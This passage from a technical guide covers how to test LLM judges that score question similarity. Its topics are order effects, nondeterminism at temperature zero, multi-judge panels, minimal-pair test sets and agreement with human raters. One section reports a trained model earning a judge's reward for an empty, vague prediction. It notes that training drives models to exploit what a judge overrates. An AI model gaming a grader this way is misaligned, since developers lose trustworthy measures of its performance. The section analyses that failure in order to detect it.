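On a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1, scores of 2 and 2 average 0.5. Scores of 0 and 4 also average 0.5, although they contradict each other completely. The average alone doesn't show whether the questions partly match or the judge is inconsistent.

Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, give a clear account of what averaging does. They studied models that score several documents in one prompt, and split each score into two parts:

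score = μ + δ

Here μ is the average score over all possible orders, and δ is the amount a particular order adds to or subtracts from that average. Several documents have too many orders to try, but two questions have only two, so μ is (s(A, B) + s(B, A)) / 2. Averaging removes δ but not the errors that occur in both orders. Suppose the correct score for a pair is 0.25, but the judge gives credit for shared wording and returns 0.5 in one order and 0.75 in the other. The average, 0.625, no longer depends on order but is still far too high.

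Using one fixed order for every pair doesn't solve the problem either. Frohmann and colleagues point out that this only selects one of the order-dependent scores. The scores look consistent because nobody has seen the ones the other order would produce.

Their results also show why a developer should check decisions as well as scores. Five of their trained models ranked documents almost equally well. But when the researchers shuffled the documents, the sets of documents scoring above a threshold overlapped by only 0.66 to 0.84, depending on the model (1 would mean identical sets). For a question judge, the equivalent measure is the share of pairs that count as a match in one order but not the other. A service that reuses stored answers could require the scores from both orders to reach its cut-off, which is stricter than averaging them.

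### Running the same prompt again

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how often judges change their verdicts when the answers stay the same. The study used 29 tasks, each with two good answers, and two small, older OpenAI models as judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. For each task, each judge was asked 50 times to pick the better answer. It was also asked 50 times to score each answer on its own, out of 10.

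His flip rate is the share of runs that depart from the most common verdict:

flip rate = 1 − (runs with the most common verdict / all runs)

The flip rate averaged 13.6%, but the medians were only 4% and 6%. Most of the instability came from a minority of tasks. For each judge, eight of the 29 tasks had flip rates above 20%, and one task reached 56%, which was possible because the judge could also declare a tie. Two randomly chosen runs disagree more often than a single run departs from the majority. With only two possible verdicts and a flip rate of 20%, they disagree 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time.

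The forced choices were much more decisive than the separate scores. The average gap between the two answers' scores was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and neither judge scored one set of answers significantly higher overall. Yet on about a third of the tasks, each judge chose the same winner in all 50 runs. Yagubyan concludes that forced choices exaggerate weak or non-existent differences. That may be right, but the scores had little room to differ because the answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and seeing two answers side by side can reveal a small but real difference. The warning still applies to question matching, because a judge asked which of two questions is closer to a third may pick one even if neither has the same intent as the third.

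The study also contains an example of the slot problem. As judge, GPT-4o-mini preferred answer A on 72% of tasks, which Yagubyan reports as a bias towards the first position. But GPT-4o-mini wrote every answer A and the larger GPT-4o wrote every answer B, and he acknowledges that the judge may have been favouring its own model's writing. He also describes the order as randomised, in which case a preference for answer A isn't necessarily a preference for the first position.

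Rating a pair of questions is more like giving separate scores than making forced choices. About 45% of the variation in the separate scores was noise from run to run, and a typical run differed from the average by around 0.6 points out of 10. Noise would probably account for a smaller share in a set of question pairs that ranged from unrelated to identical, because the real differences between pairs would be larger.

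### Why temperature zero isn't enough

Yagubyan's main tests used a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of each token is. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always get the same reply. In Yagubyan's tests at zero, the flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but one task still flipped half the time.

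The probabilities themselves can shift. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c may differ in its last digit from a + (b + c). A provider's servers process many users' requests together, and the mix of requests can change the order of the additions. Some models use only a few of their internal networks for each token, and the other requests can affect which ones. The hardware may also vary. These shifts don't matter when one score is far more probable than the rest, but even a tiny one can change the result when two scores, such as 0.5 and 0.75, are almost tied.

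Ayyagari treats these as likely causes but didn't test them separately. He measured the effect by running four judges ten times each at temperature zero on one cloud platform. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts for comparing chatbots, the flip rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer can't assume that one model will be as stable as another, even if both come from the same company.

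In a pilot test, one judge's flip rate was 2.86% with the answers in one order and 2.89% with the order reversed. Instability between runs and dependence on order are separate problems, and testing for one gives little information about the other.

Much of the instability disappeared from the totals. With Gemini as the judge, the top-ranked chatbots were the same in all ten runs, because changes in one direction mostly cancelled changes in the other. This cancellation does not help a service that acts on individual pairs.

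### Why more runs can't replace another judge

Averaging repeated runs of a prompt reduces only the errors that vary between runs. Suppose a judge scores pairs with similar wording 0.15 too high on average, and its scores vary randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 0.10. The typical error of a single score is √(0.15² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.18. Averaging ten runs reduces it to about 0.153, and more runs cannot bring it below 0.15.

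In Yagubyan's study, a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. That is the number of runs needed to find the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong. His two judges agreed on the preferred answer in only 22 of the 29 tasks, for a kappa of 0.51. Ayyagari checked 15 comparisons between chatbots where he had reason to expect a particular winner. Twelve came out as expected in all ten runs with Gemini as the judge, but only eight did so with every judge that evaluated them.

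A second judge helps most when its errors are different. If each of k judges has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is:

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)

With a correlation of 0.6, five judges reduce the variance by only 32%, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than 40%. Adding judges doesn't reduce a bias they all share. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* that judges with a shared bias can agree with one another and still be wrong. They cite evidence that a panel of small judges from different model families can match human judgments better than one large judge. Their own panel of five also exposed a fault in a single judge, which reported invented claims in answers where the other four found none.

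A panel of models can also agree on a question that people still dispute. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Agreement, measured by alpha, where 1 is perfect, was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among a panel of three leading models. The examiners had split two to one over how to grade the answers. Of the 26 models, 22 gave scores in or near the range of the two who agreed, and only one came close to the third. The models were consistent because they adopted the majority's reading. Similarly, five model judges might all take a "decent" battery to mean one that lasts a long time on a charge, while people remain divided over whether it also means one that ages well.

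Judges may also use the scale differently. All seven judges in Aksoy and colleagues' study penalised an inserted "not" more than a changed name, and a changed name more than a swap of "and" and "or". But when they compared a single sentence with its negation, their average scores ranged from 18 to 52 out of 100. A cut-off that suits one judge may therefore be wrong for another. If a panel averages its judges' raw scores, the judges that use more of the scale will have more influence on how the pairs rank.

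### A worked swap test

Suppose a judge scores 100 pairs of questions in both orders, where each pair has one question from a trained student and one from an untrained student. The two scores are identical for 88 pairs and differ by one step of 0.25 for the other 12. In 9 of those 12, the score is higher when the trained student's question comes first.

The mean absolute difference is 12 × 0.25 / 100 = 0.03. The mean signed difference is smaller, (9 − 3) × 0.25 / 100 = 0.015, because differences in opposite directions partly cancel. The 95% Wilson interval for the share of pairs whose score changes is about 7% to 20%.

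A sign test checks whether the changes favour one direction. If each of the 12 changes were equally likely to go either way, the probability of 9 or more going in the direction seen here would be (220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096, or about 0.073. Doubling this to include splits at least as uneven in the other direction gives p ≈ 0.15. That isn't low enough to establish a consistent effect, but 12 pairs are too few to rule one out. With the same proportions in 1,000 pairs, 90 of 120 changes would go one way and p would be far below 0.001, although the mean absolute difference would still be 0.03.

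The direction is meaningful only because the two slots correspond to the two students. If someone had assigned the labels A and B arbitrarily, swapping them for a pair would reverse its sign, and the 9-to-3 split would be meaningless. In that case the developer could instead assign the labels by a property such as the questions' relative length or breadth.

The 12 changes may not come from order at all. To find out, the developer needs to run each order twice, which takes 400 calls instead of 200. If 11 pairs also change when the order stays the same, order adds little. If only one does, order is responsible for most of the changes. (The software must make a new call each time, since a stored reply would make the judge look perfectly stable.)

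A study of question pairs should report:

- the model version, the temperature, the number of runs and how it assigned questions to slots;
- the share of pairs whose score changes when the order is reversed, and the share that changes when it isn't;
- the mean absolute difference, and the signed difference if the slots correspond to methods;
- the share of pairs that cross the cut-off for a match;
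- the results for each judge separately, before any averaging.

More runs are worthwhile when individual pairs matter and their scores vary. Ayyagari recommends at least five. An alternative that takes fewer runs is to score every pair twice in each order, then add runs only for pairs whose scores differ or are close to the cut-off.

For a study that reports averages, scoring new pairs is usually a better use of the money than rescoring the same ones. Suppose the true scores of pairs have a standard deviation of 0.30 and the noise between runs has a standard deviation of 0.10. With 1,000 calls, scoring 1,000 pairs once gives the average a standard error of 0.010, while scoring 200 pairs five times gives 0.021. Assigning the question order at random keeps the single scores from favouring one method.

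A second judge, preferably from another developer, is worth adding whenever a conclusion rests on one model's scores, even if those scores are stable. If the two judges disagree about which method is better, a third would only show which view is more common among models. The question pairs on which the judges disagree are the best ones for people to check first.

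## Testing whether the score measures intent

To test whether a judge measures intent, a developer has to change what one of the questions asks and check that the score falls. Swapping the order of the questions or repeating the prompt can't show this, because the correct score stays the same.

### How a consistent judge can be wrong

A judge that scores only the topic two questions share could look perfectly reliable. It will give "How should I aerate a lawn?" and "Why should I aerate a lawn?" a high score every time, because their topic never changes. The same applies to a judge that scores shared vocabulary, similar length or shared reasoning, since these don't change either.

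Repeated votes reveal only some of these errors. In *Edit Recommendation* (2026), a judge voted three times on whether a predicted editing request would lead to the same edit as the user's actual request. One person, who couldn't see the verdicts, checked 100 pairs and agreed with the judge on 93. The votes split on four pairs, and the person disagreed with the judge on two of those, so a split vote was a useful warning. But the votes were unanimous on the other five pairs where the person and the judge disagreed.

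Instructing a model to judge intent doesn't guarantee that it will. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) used a small Llama model, instructed to "judge meaning, not wording", to label 13,669 pairs of questions by whether a full answer to one would also answer the other. The researchers compared two ways of running models from the same family and noted that agreement between them measured consistency rather than correctness.

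Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured both halves of the problem. They edited scientific claims, sometimes keeping the meaning and sometimes making the claim go further than its evidence, and calculated two shares for each judge:

S = meaning-preserving edits that leave the verdict unchanged / all meaning-preserving edits

R = meaning-changing edits that change the verdict / all meaning-changing edits

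Seven judges had an average S of 0.945 but an average R of only 0.319. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R, at 0.561. The two most stable judges, each with an S of 0.979, had the lowest R values, 0.168 and 0.093, so choosing a judge by stability alone would have meant choosing one of the worst.

A question judge has an easier task because it is given both questions together, whereas these judges graded each version of a claim separately. It should therefore detect more of the changes. These judges were also mostly small, cheap models. The figures are a good reason to test a question judge for sensitivity, but they don't estimate how often it will fail.

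### Building a set of minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in a single element. The table below gives six minimal pairs in which that element changes the intent, followed by two pairs whose texts have the same intent. The expected scores are based on the anchors in the untested prompt for general questions given earlier.

| Change | Question A | Question B | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
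| Named entity | How do I cancel my Netflix subscription? | How do I cancel my Spotify subscription? | 0.25 |
| Time | What was France's unemployment rate in 2019? | What was France's unemployment rate in 2024? | 0.25 |
| Quantity | How much does it cost to post a 1 kg parcel? | How much does it cost to post a 10 kg parcel? | 0.25 |
| Polarity | Which plants grow well in shade? | Which plants don't grow well in shade? | 0.25 |
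| Scope | What are the side effects of ibuprofen? | What are the serious side effects of ibuprofen? | 0.5 |
| "How" to "why" | How should I aerate a lawn? | Why should I aerate a lawn? | 0.25 |
| One word, same intent | Is the museum open on Mondays? | Is the museum closed on Mondays? | 1 |
| Paraphrase | Can my dog have honey? | What's the word on my dog having honey? | 1 |

Singh and colleagues give the last pair as an example of questions that a service should treat as interchangeable, even though their embedding similarity can fall below a strict threshold.

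The test set needs pairs like the museum one, which have similar wording and the same intent. Reversing the polarity of a yes-or-no question usually keeps the intent the same, because answering one version answers the other. Without such pairs, every pair with similar wording would have different intents and every reworded pair would have the same intent, so a judge could get full marks by giving high scores to questions with few words in common. The set also needs unrelated pairs, such as the lawn and dog questions, which differ in both wording and intent.

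Chen and colleagues found a similar flaw in RewardBench, a benchmark for models that score answers. Its designers tried to keep the better answer in each pair from being longer, so that a model couldn't succeed by picking the longer one. In the published pairs, the shorter answer was better 59.7% of the time, so a model could beat chance by always picking the shorter one. Before using a set of question pairs, a developer should check how well word overlap and length predict the expected scores, in either direction.

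People should set those scores. Chen and colleagues had a model write the edits and asked three annotators whether each had changed what the claim asserted. The majority confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to overstate a claim. Of the 190 meant to preserve the meaning, the researchers could use only 96. Some had added phrases such as "as is well known", which look like padding but assert something new. A model could likewise change a question's intent by paraphrasing "How do I remove a tick?" as "What's the safest way to remove a tick?"

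If the model that checks the pairs makes the same mistakes as the tested model, it may discard the pairs that the tested model would get wrong. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examines this risk for pairs of sentences that test grammar. It uses 348 pairs, each judged by about 20 people, and 1,693 pairs in Quebec French with 12 judgements each, and reports that validation by models made the benchmarks easier.

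### Reading the pattern of errors

Different faults produce different patterns:

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Changed pairs and paraphrases all score high | The judge is scoring the topic, or is very lenient |
| Changed pairs score high, but paraphrases score low | The judge is scoring the wording |
| Only the pairs with different dates score too high | The judge overlooks time |
| The museum pair and the paraphrases score low | The judge treats any difference as a difference in intent |
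| The ibuprofen pair gets 0.5 in one order and 1 in the other | The judge tests whether an answer fits in only one direction, which a swap test would also reveal |
| Adding a long greeting to one question lowers the score | Length or surrounding text affects the score |

A single average would hide these patterns. A judge that always gives 1, regardless of the questions, accepts every same-intent pair and rejects no changed ones, so it averages 50%. A judge that always gives 0 does the opposite and gets the same average.

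Comparing two judges at the same cut-off can also mislead. Suppose that at a cut-off of 0.75, judge X rejects 90% of changed pairs and accepts 60% of same-intent pairs, while judge Y rejects 70% and accepts 95%. If X needs a cut-off of 0.5 to accept 95% of same-intent pairs, and at that cut-off rejects only 50% of changed pairs, then Y is better at separating the two kinds of pair. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a cut-off for each judge at which S was at least 0.90 before comparing R.

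The test needs a fair number of pairs for each type of change. If a judge makes no mistakes on ten pairs with different dates, its true error rate on such pairs could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With 30 pairs and no mistakes, the limit is about 10%.

Shared reasoning needs its own test, in which the developer varies the questions and the reasoning around them independently. These average scores are invented:

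| | Same reasoning | Different reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same question** | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| **Different questions** | 0.55 | 0.30 |

Changing the question lowers the score by 0.45 on average, and changing the reasoning lowers it by 0.20. The second figure should be zero, because the score is meant to measure only intent. Running this test on the judge that Ambati and colleagues used to compare students' questions would show directly whether it raised scores for shared reasoning, as the rose problem suggests it might have.

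### Checking each difference separately

A system can check for specific differences one at a time instead of relying on an overall score. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (Rathore, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a PayPal system that answers analysts' questions about business data and stores the answers for reuse. The researchers found that questions about the same figure in the first quarters of 2024 and 2025 often had an embedding similarity above 0.95, as did questions about revenue growth and revenue decline.

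They identified four ways in which embeddings confuse questions. The questions may name different entities, including metrics, regions and time periods. They may request different kinds of analysis, such as a single figure or a comparison. One may reverse the other's polarity. Or the stored answer may be out of date, even though the new question has the same wording.

The system uses embedding similarity only as a first filter. It then runs a check for each kind of confusion and reuses the stored answer only if the question passes every check. The checks use fixed rules rather than a judge model's score. Before running them, the system replaces synonyms with standard names from a list of more than 150 entries.

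Rathore and colleagues tested the system on 200 questions, which they had expanded from 50 handwritten ones:

| Type of question | Handwritten | Expanded set | Stored answer reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 12 | 54 | 47 |
| Different entity | 15 | 62 | 0 |
| Different kind of analysis | 10 | 36 | 0 |
| Reversed polarity | 8 | 30 | 0 |
| Edge cases | 5 | 18 | 0 |

All 146 questions in the last four rows passed the embedding filter, so a system that used only that filter, with the same threshold, would have answered them all wrongly. The separate checks rejected all of them. The seven missed matches were paraphrases that scored below the embedding threshold, so the checks accepted every paraphrase that reached them.

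Separate checks help because similarities elsewhere can't make up for one decisive difference. Suppose two questions about a company's revenue match on metric, region, period and kind of analysis but differ in direction, because one is about growth and the other about decline. The pair fails if all five elements must match, but if a judge averages them, it scores 0.8 and passes a cut-off of 0.75.

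However, adding checks makes the system wrongly reject more paraphrases. If four independent checks each wrongly reject 3% of paraphrases, together they reject about 11% (1 − 0.97⁴). Extra checks also don't help on minimal pairs. When two questions differ only in their dates, only the date check can catch the difference, so the system does no better on that pair than the date check alone.

*Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) gives an example of such a failure. Its system rejects a match if either question names an entity that the other doesn't. On 20 deliberately difficult pairs, embedding similarity alone would have accepted all 20, and the entity check blocked 15. It missed the other five because unusual phrasing kept the software from recognising any entity. With so few pairs, the true share blocked could be from about 53% to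 89%.

The perfect record in the PayPal test needs careful reading because Rathore and colleagues wrote the test around the confusions their checks target. They acknowledge that the result applies to such questions rather than to ordinary traffic. They didn't run an existing caching system for comparison. The test set has no category for out-of-date answers, although the edge cases may include some. An unanticipated difference between two questions, such as a total in one and an average in the other, might pass every check.

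The 146 questions also came from only 38 handwritten ones, and variants of one question may succeed or fail together. If all 146 were independent, zero errors would put the true error rate on such questions below about 2%, at 95% confidence. Counting only the 38 raises that limit to nearly 8%.

A judge model could use the same approach by giving separate yes-or-no verdicts on whether the two questions match in entity, time, quantity, polarity and the information requested. Software would then declare a match only if all five verdicts were yes. It is less clear whether this would beat a single verdict from a strong model. Singh and colleagues tested a judge that applied similar criteria in a single verdict, and it almost always agreed with people. Naming the differences in the prompt may therefore matter more than recording a verdict on each. Running both formats on the same minimal pairs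 would show which is more accurate.

### Agreement among judges and agreement with people

It is tempting to skip such tests and rely on several judges agreeing. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested how far agreement among judges implies agreement with people. Five judge models and three people scored 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. For each thing they scored, the researchers calculated the average correlation between two judges, between two people, and between a judge and a person:

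| What they scored | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations (invented content) | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

Mukherjee and colleagues treat the first two as subjective. On these, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but agreement between a judge and a person was only 58% and 66% of the agreement between two people. For task quality, which depends on whether an answer meets requirements a reader can verify, the figure was 88%.

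The judges' shared tendencies persisted on the verifiable task. Their agreement with one another exceeded their agreement with people by 0.112, almost the same as the 0.110 for hallucinations. The two tasks differed in how close the judges came to the level of agreement that people reached among themselves.

Averaging judges also helped more on the verifiable task. Mukherjee and colleagues set aside one of three people at a time, then compared that person and the judges with the average of the other two people. On task quality, the average of two judges came closer to that average than the person set aside did. On the two subjective tasks, they estimate that averaging any number of similar judges would not match the people as closely as one person does. That estimate extrapolates from only five judges, and the gap for hallucinations is tiny, with a correlation of about 0.43 for the judges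 and 0.44 for the person.

They also tested 14 judges on health advice in three Indian languages. The correlation, averaged over four subjective criteria, was 0.180 between two judges and 0.093 between a judge and the human scores.

Mukherjee and colleagues note that they had only one verifiable criterion and that the results may not extend to other languages or kinds of data. The gap between the judges' agreement with one another and their agreement with people ranged from 0.227 in Bengali to 0.005 in Telugu. The researchers also cannot tell whether the judges missed what mattered to people or gave it less weight. Ambiguous items and inconsistent human scores could also explain part of the pattern.

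Some judgments about question intent, such as whether two students need the same quantity, are close to verifiable, but others, such as what counts as a "decent" battery, are not. A precise definition of intent should make agreement among judges better evidence that they are right. Judges can still share errors, however, and a developer who has people review only the pairs on which judges disagree will miss them. The sample should also include some pairs on which all the judges agree.

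### A judge that accepted an empty prediction

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes a case where a judge model reported a match although there was almost nothing to compare. The researchers trained a small Qwen model to predict what it would observe after each action in a text game about household tasks. In one version, a much larger Qwen model compared each prediction with the actual observation. They prompted the larger model to give 1 if the prediction contained all the important information for the task, and 0 otherwise.

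In the published example, the action was to go to a countertop. The game then listed what was there, including an apple, some bread, two knives and a potato. The model had predicted only that the next observation "will describe the contents of countertop 1" or mention anything special about it. The judge gave this a 1, although the prediction named none of the objects. The prompt required a written analysis before the score, but this didn't prevent the mistake.

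The researchers also measured how many tasks the model completed after different kinds of training:

| Training signal | Household tasks completed | Customer-service tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Judge, scores of 0 or 1 only | 14.5% | 31.3% |
| Judge, any score from 0 to 1 | 3.6% | 33.7% |
| Embedding similarity | 32.6% | 38.8% |

Training on the judge's graded scores made the model much worse at household tasks. The researchers attribute this to the judge's unreliability, including its tendency to reward meaningless predictions. They don't report how often it rewarded such predictions, so we can't tell how much of the decline this caused. The judge's scores did less harm on the customer-service tasks, which a different Qwen model performed.

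Embedding similarity worked better here, even though it handles minimal pairs poorly. An embedding can separate a vague promise to describe a countertop from a list of what is on it, because the two have little in common.

Training also makes this kind of fault more likely to appear. A model rewarded for high scores will learn to produce whatever the judge overrates, even if ordinary predictions would rarely expose the problem. A developer who trains a system on a judge's scores shouldn't rely on that judge alone to show that the system improved.

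The equivalent for questions is a prediction such as "Could you tell me more about this?", which fits almost anything a user might ask next. Zeng and colleagues' rule against predictions that describe the user would exclude "The user will ask for details", but not this one. A test set should therefore pair several vague questions like this with specific ones. If these pairs score above 0.25, the judge is scoring vague predictions too high.

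### Judges from the same family as the text

In that study, the judge and the model in training both came from the Qwen family, as did the judge and students in Ambati and colleagues' comparison. The researchers didn't try a judge from another family, so we can't tell from this example whether favouritism towards the same family caused the error.

Most research on favouritism concerns scores for quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, point out that a judge may give its own answers high scores simply because they are good. They therefore used human scores to account for quality. Leaving out adjustments for the judge and the criterion, their model is:

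judge's score = a + b × human score + g × own + f × family + error

Here "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer, and "family" is 1 if another model from its family did. Otherwise, each is 0. If g is 0.02, the judge scores its own answers 0.02 higher than equally good answers from an unrelated model.

Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained people scored each answer on several criteria. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in their families. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers unusually harshly. The effects were small, but similar in size to the 0.02 gap between GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores, so they could change which model ranked higher.

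These models are old, and the method assumes that the human scores are unbiased. If people and judges differ in how much they like long answers, for instance, that difference could look like favouritism, although adjusting for length barely changed the results. Family bias isn't universal. Mukherjee and colleagues found no such effect in the health data, where two of the three models that wrote the answers also served as judges.

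A judge model's bias towards a certain style can directly raise the quality score it gives an answer. How that bias would affect a similarity score is less obvious, because a preference for the style of two questions is no reason to think that they ask the same thing. If both questions come from the judge's own model family, the bias also gives it no reason to favour one over the other.

The model family that wrote a question could still affect the score indirectly. Two questions from one family may share phrases that the judge mistakes for shared intent. The judge may also interpret a vague question much as a related model would, which could raise its score for that model's predictions even if they are no closer to what the user asked. This second possibility matters most when a study scores predictions from different families against the same users' questions.

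A developer can test for this with two judges, each from the same family as one of the systems. In this invented example, both judges compare the systems' predictions with the users' actual questions:

| | Predictions from family X | Predictions from family Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge from family X** | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| **Judge from family Y** | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The judge from family X scores X's predictions 0.04 higher than Y's, and the judge from family Y scores them 0.02 lower. Each judge therefore favours its own family relative to the other judge. The 0.06 difference can't come from one system being better, which would shift both judges' comparisons equally, or from one judge being more lenient, which would raise both systems' scores equally. The table can't show whether one or both judges are biased, or which system is better. To find out, the developer needs people to score some of the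 same pairs.

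## Comparing the judge with people and correcting its results

Before comparing a judge with people, a developer should find out how much the people agree with one another, because they can disagree a great deal about question pairs.

### How four people scored the same questions

Leonardelli and colleagues' 2025 contest on learning from disagreement included Par, a dataset of 500 pairs of Quora questions. The same four annotators scored every pair from −5 to 5 for how closely the questions paraphrased each other, and wrote a short reason for each score. For "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?", they gave −1, −3, 5 and 4. The average, 1.25, is more than two points from any of their scores.

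In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that the average gap between two annotators across the dataset ranged from 1.52 to 4.17 points, depending on the pair. On a judge's scale from 0 to 1, 4.17 points would be 0.42, or more than one and a half steps of 0.25.

Carelessness doesn't explain most of this. One annotator gave low scores 59.2% of the time, while another gave high scores 79.2% of the time. A simple classifier that saw a single score and its written reason could tell which of the four people had produced them in 87.5% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. Chen and colleagues also describe what each person's reasons tended to compare. The last column below is the writer's own reading:

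| Annotator | What the written reasons compare | Closest idea |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | What exactly each question asks, such as whether something matters or how much it matters | The asker's goal |
| 1 | Whether the questions share a topic | Topic |
| 2 | Shared phrases, subject area and sentence template | Wording |
| 3 | Whether the two questions would lead to the same answer | Answer substitution |

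Annotator 1 gave many low scores, and annotator 2 gave many high ones. All four annotators were rating paraphrases, but together they used most of the definitions that a judge's designer has to choose from.

The annotators also used the numbers differently. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) noticed that one annotator gave 0 to most pairs that didn't contradict each other, even unrelated ones, where the others would give negative scores. Two of the others rarely used 0. Averaging the raw scores therefore mixes zeros and negative scores that both mean "unrelated".

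These habits are regular enough to predict. Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, trained a model to predict each annotator's scores. On a test of 50 pairs, its predictions were off by 1.2 points on average when the prompt included about 35 of that person's earlier scores and reasons, and by 2.2 when it included only one. A judge can therefore agree well with one person and badly with another, so researchers who report a judge's agreement with people should state which people and what standard they used. Raters given a precise definition of intent would probably agree more closely than these four did.

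### Errors in Quora's own labels

Quora's data has one label per pair and no written reasons. Some labels look like mistakes, such as "duplicate" for the pair about Trump and Snowden, but we can't tell from a single label whether someone made a mistake or consistently judged by topic, as annotator 1 did.

Either way, bad labels lower a good judge's measured accuracy. If a judge is right on a share a of pairs, and a share e of the labels are wrong at random, the two will agree on:

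a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With a = 0.95 and an invented e of 0.10, that comes to 0.86. A system that had learned the labels' errors from training data could score higher than this judge while being wrong more often. To estimate e, someone would have to relabel a random sample of the pairs under a stated definition.

When annotators disagree, a second round of annotation can help separate slips from real differences. Leonardelli and colleagues describe VariErr, a dataset that used this method for pairs of statements. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs and wrote 1,933 explanations for their labels. They then judged whether each label was valid given its explanation, producing 7,732 verdicts. If an annotator rejects their own label on rereading, it was probably a slip. If the annotator stands by it and the others accept it too, the pair has more than one reasonable reading. The same procedure would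 work for question pairs, but everything would have to be scored twice.

### Choosing the pairs that people will score

Most projects can afford human scores for only a few hundred pairs. A random sample of that size may contain few real matches and few pairs near the cut-off, where the judge's errors change decisions. It is better to sample from every score level and take more pairs from the levels on either side of the cut-off.

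The developer must then undo that choice in the arithmetic. Suppose a judge scored 1,000 pairs, a score of 0.75 or more counts as a match, and people checked 280 of the pairs (all the numbers are invented):

| Judge's score | All pairs | Pairs checked | Real matches among them | Estimated real matches in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 400 | 40 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 80 | 16 | 40 |
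| 0.75 | 100 | 80 | 56 | 70 |
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 36 | 45 |

In the checked sample, the judge found 92 of 109 real matches, a recall of 84%. Scaling up to all 1,000 pairs gives an estimated 115 of 165, or 70%. The raw figure is too high because the sample contained only a tenth of the pairs that scored 0.25, so it under-represented the matches missed there. The 40 pairs checked from the top row contained no matches, but at 95% confidence the true rate there could still be as high as 7%, which would mean about 18 more missed matches among the row's 250 pairs.

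The raters shouldn't see the judge's scores, because an unsure rater who saw a 0.75 would move towards it. They also shouldn't know which system produced each question. They need the same definition and anchors as the judge, and the same lower-score rule if it uses one.

At least two people should score every pair independently. The developer should keep each person's original score and reason, even if they later agree on a single score, because the original scores are the only evidence of how much people disagree. A file that contains only the agreed scores may not distinguish a pair scored 0.25 and 1 from a pair that both people scored 0.5.

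### Which agreement statistic to use

The right statistic depends on the kind of score and the number of raters:

| Statistic | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters give verdicts with no order, such as match or no match |
| Weighted kappa | Two raters use a short ordered scale, so a near miss should count for less than a large one |
| Krippendorff's alpha | There are several raters, or some pairs lack some raters' scores |
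| Intraclass correlation | The scores are numerical and several raters scored every pair |

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it has versions for categories, ordered scores and numbers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff report an alpha of 0.86 among the people who rated sentiment, but 0.68 among those who rated toxicity. The absolute-agreement form of the intraclass correlation, described earlier, is the safer choice.

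An ordinary correlation can hide a judge that is consistently too strict. Suppose a judge and a person score 100 pairs on a three-point scale:

| | Person: 0 | Person: 0.5 | Person: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: 0** | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| **Judge: 0.5** | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| **Judge: 1** | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Whenever the judge and the person differ, the judge's score is one step lower. The judge's average is 0.25 and the person's is 0.45. If only a score of 1 counts as a match, the judge finds 10 matches and the person finds 30. Their scores still have a correlation of 0.81, which many papers would call strong.

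Weighted kappa compares the average size of the disagreements with the size that chance would produce. Forty pairs differ by 0.5, so the observed disagreement is 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20. The expected disagreement comes from the row and column totals. The judge gives 0, 0.5 and 1 to 60%, 30% and 10% of pairs, and the person gives them to 40%, 30% and 30%. By chance, the two would be one step apart on 42% of pairs and two steps apart on 22%, for an expected disagreement of 0.42 × 0.5 + 0.22 × 1 = 0.43. Weighted kappa is then:

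1 − 0.20 / 0.43 = 0.53

Plain kappa, which counts every disagreement equally, is 0.38 on the same table. Some software squares the distances between scores, which gives 0.69. A paper should therefore state which weights it used. It should also report the table, or at least the average signed difference, which is −0.20 here.

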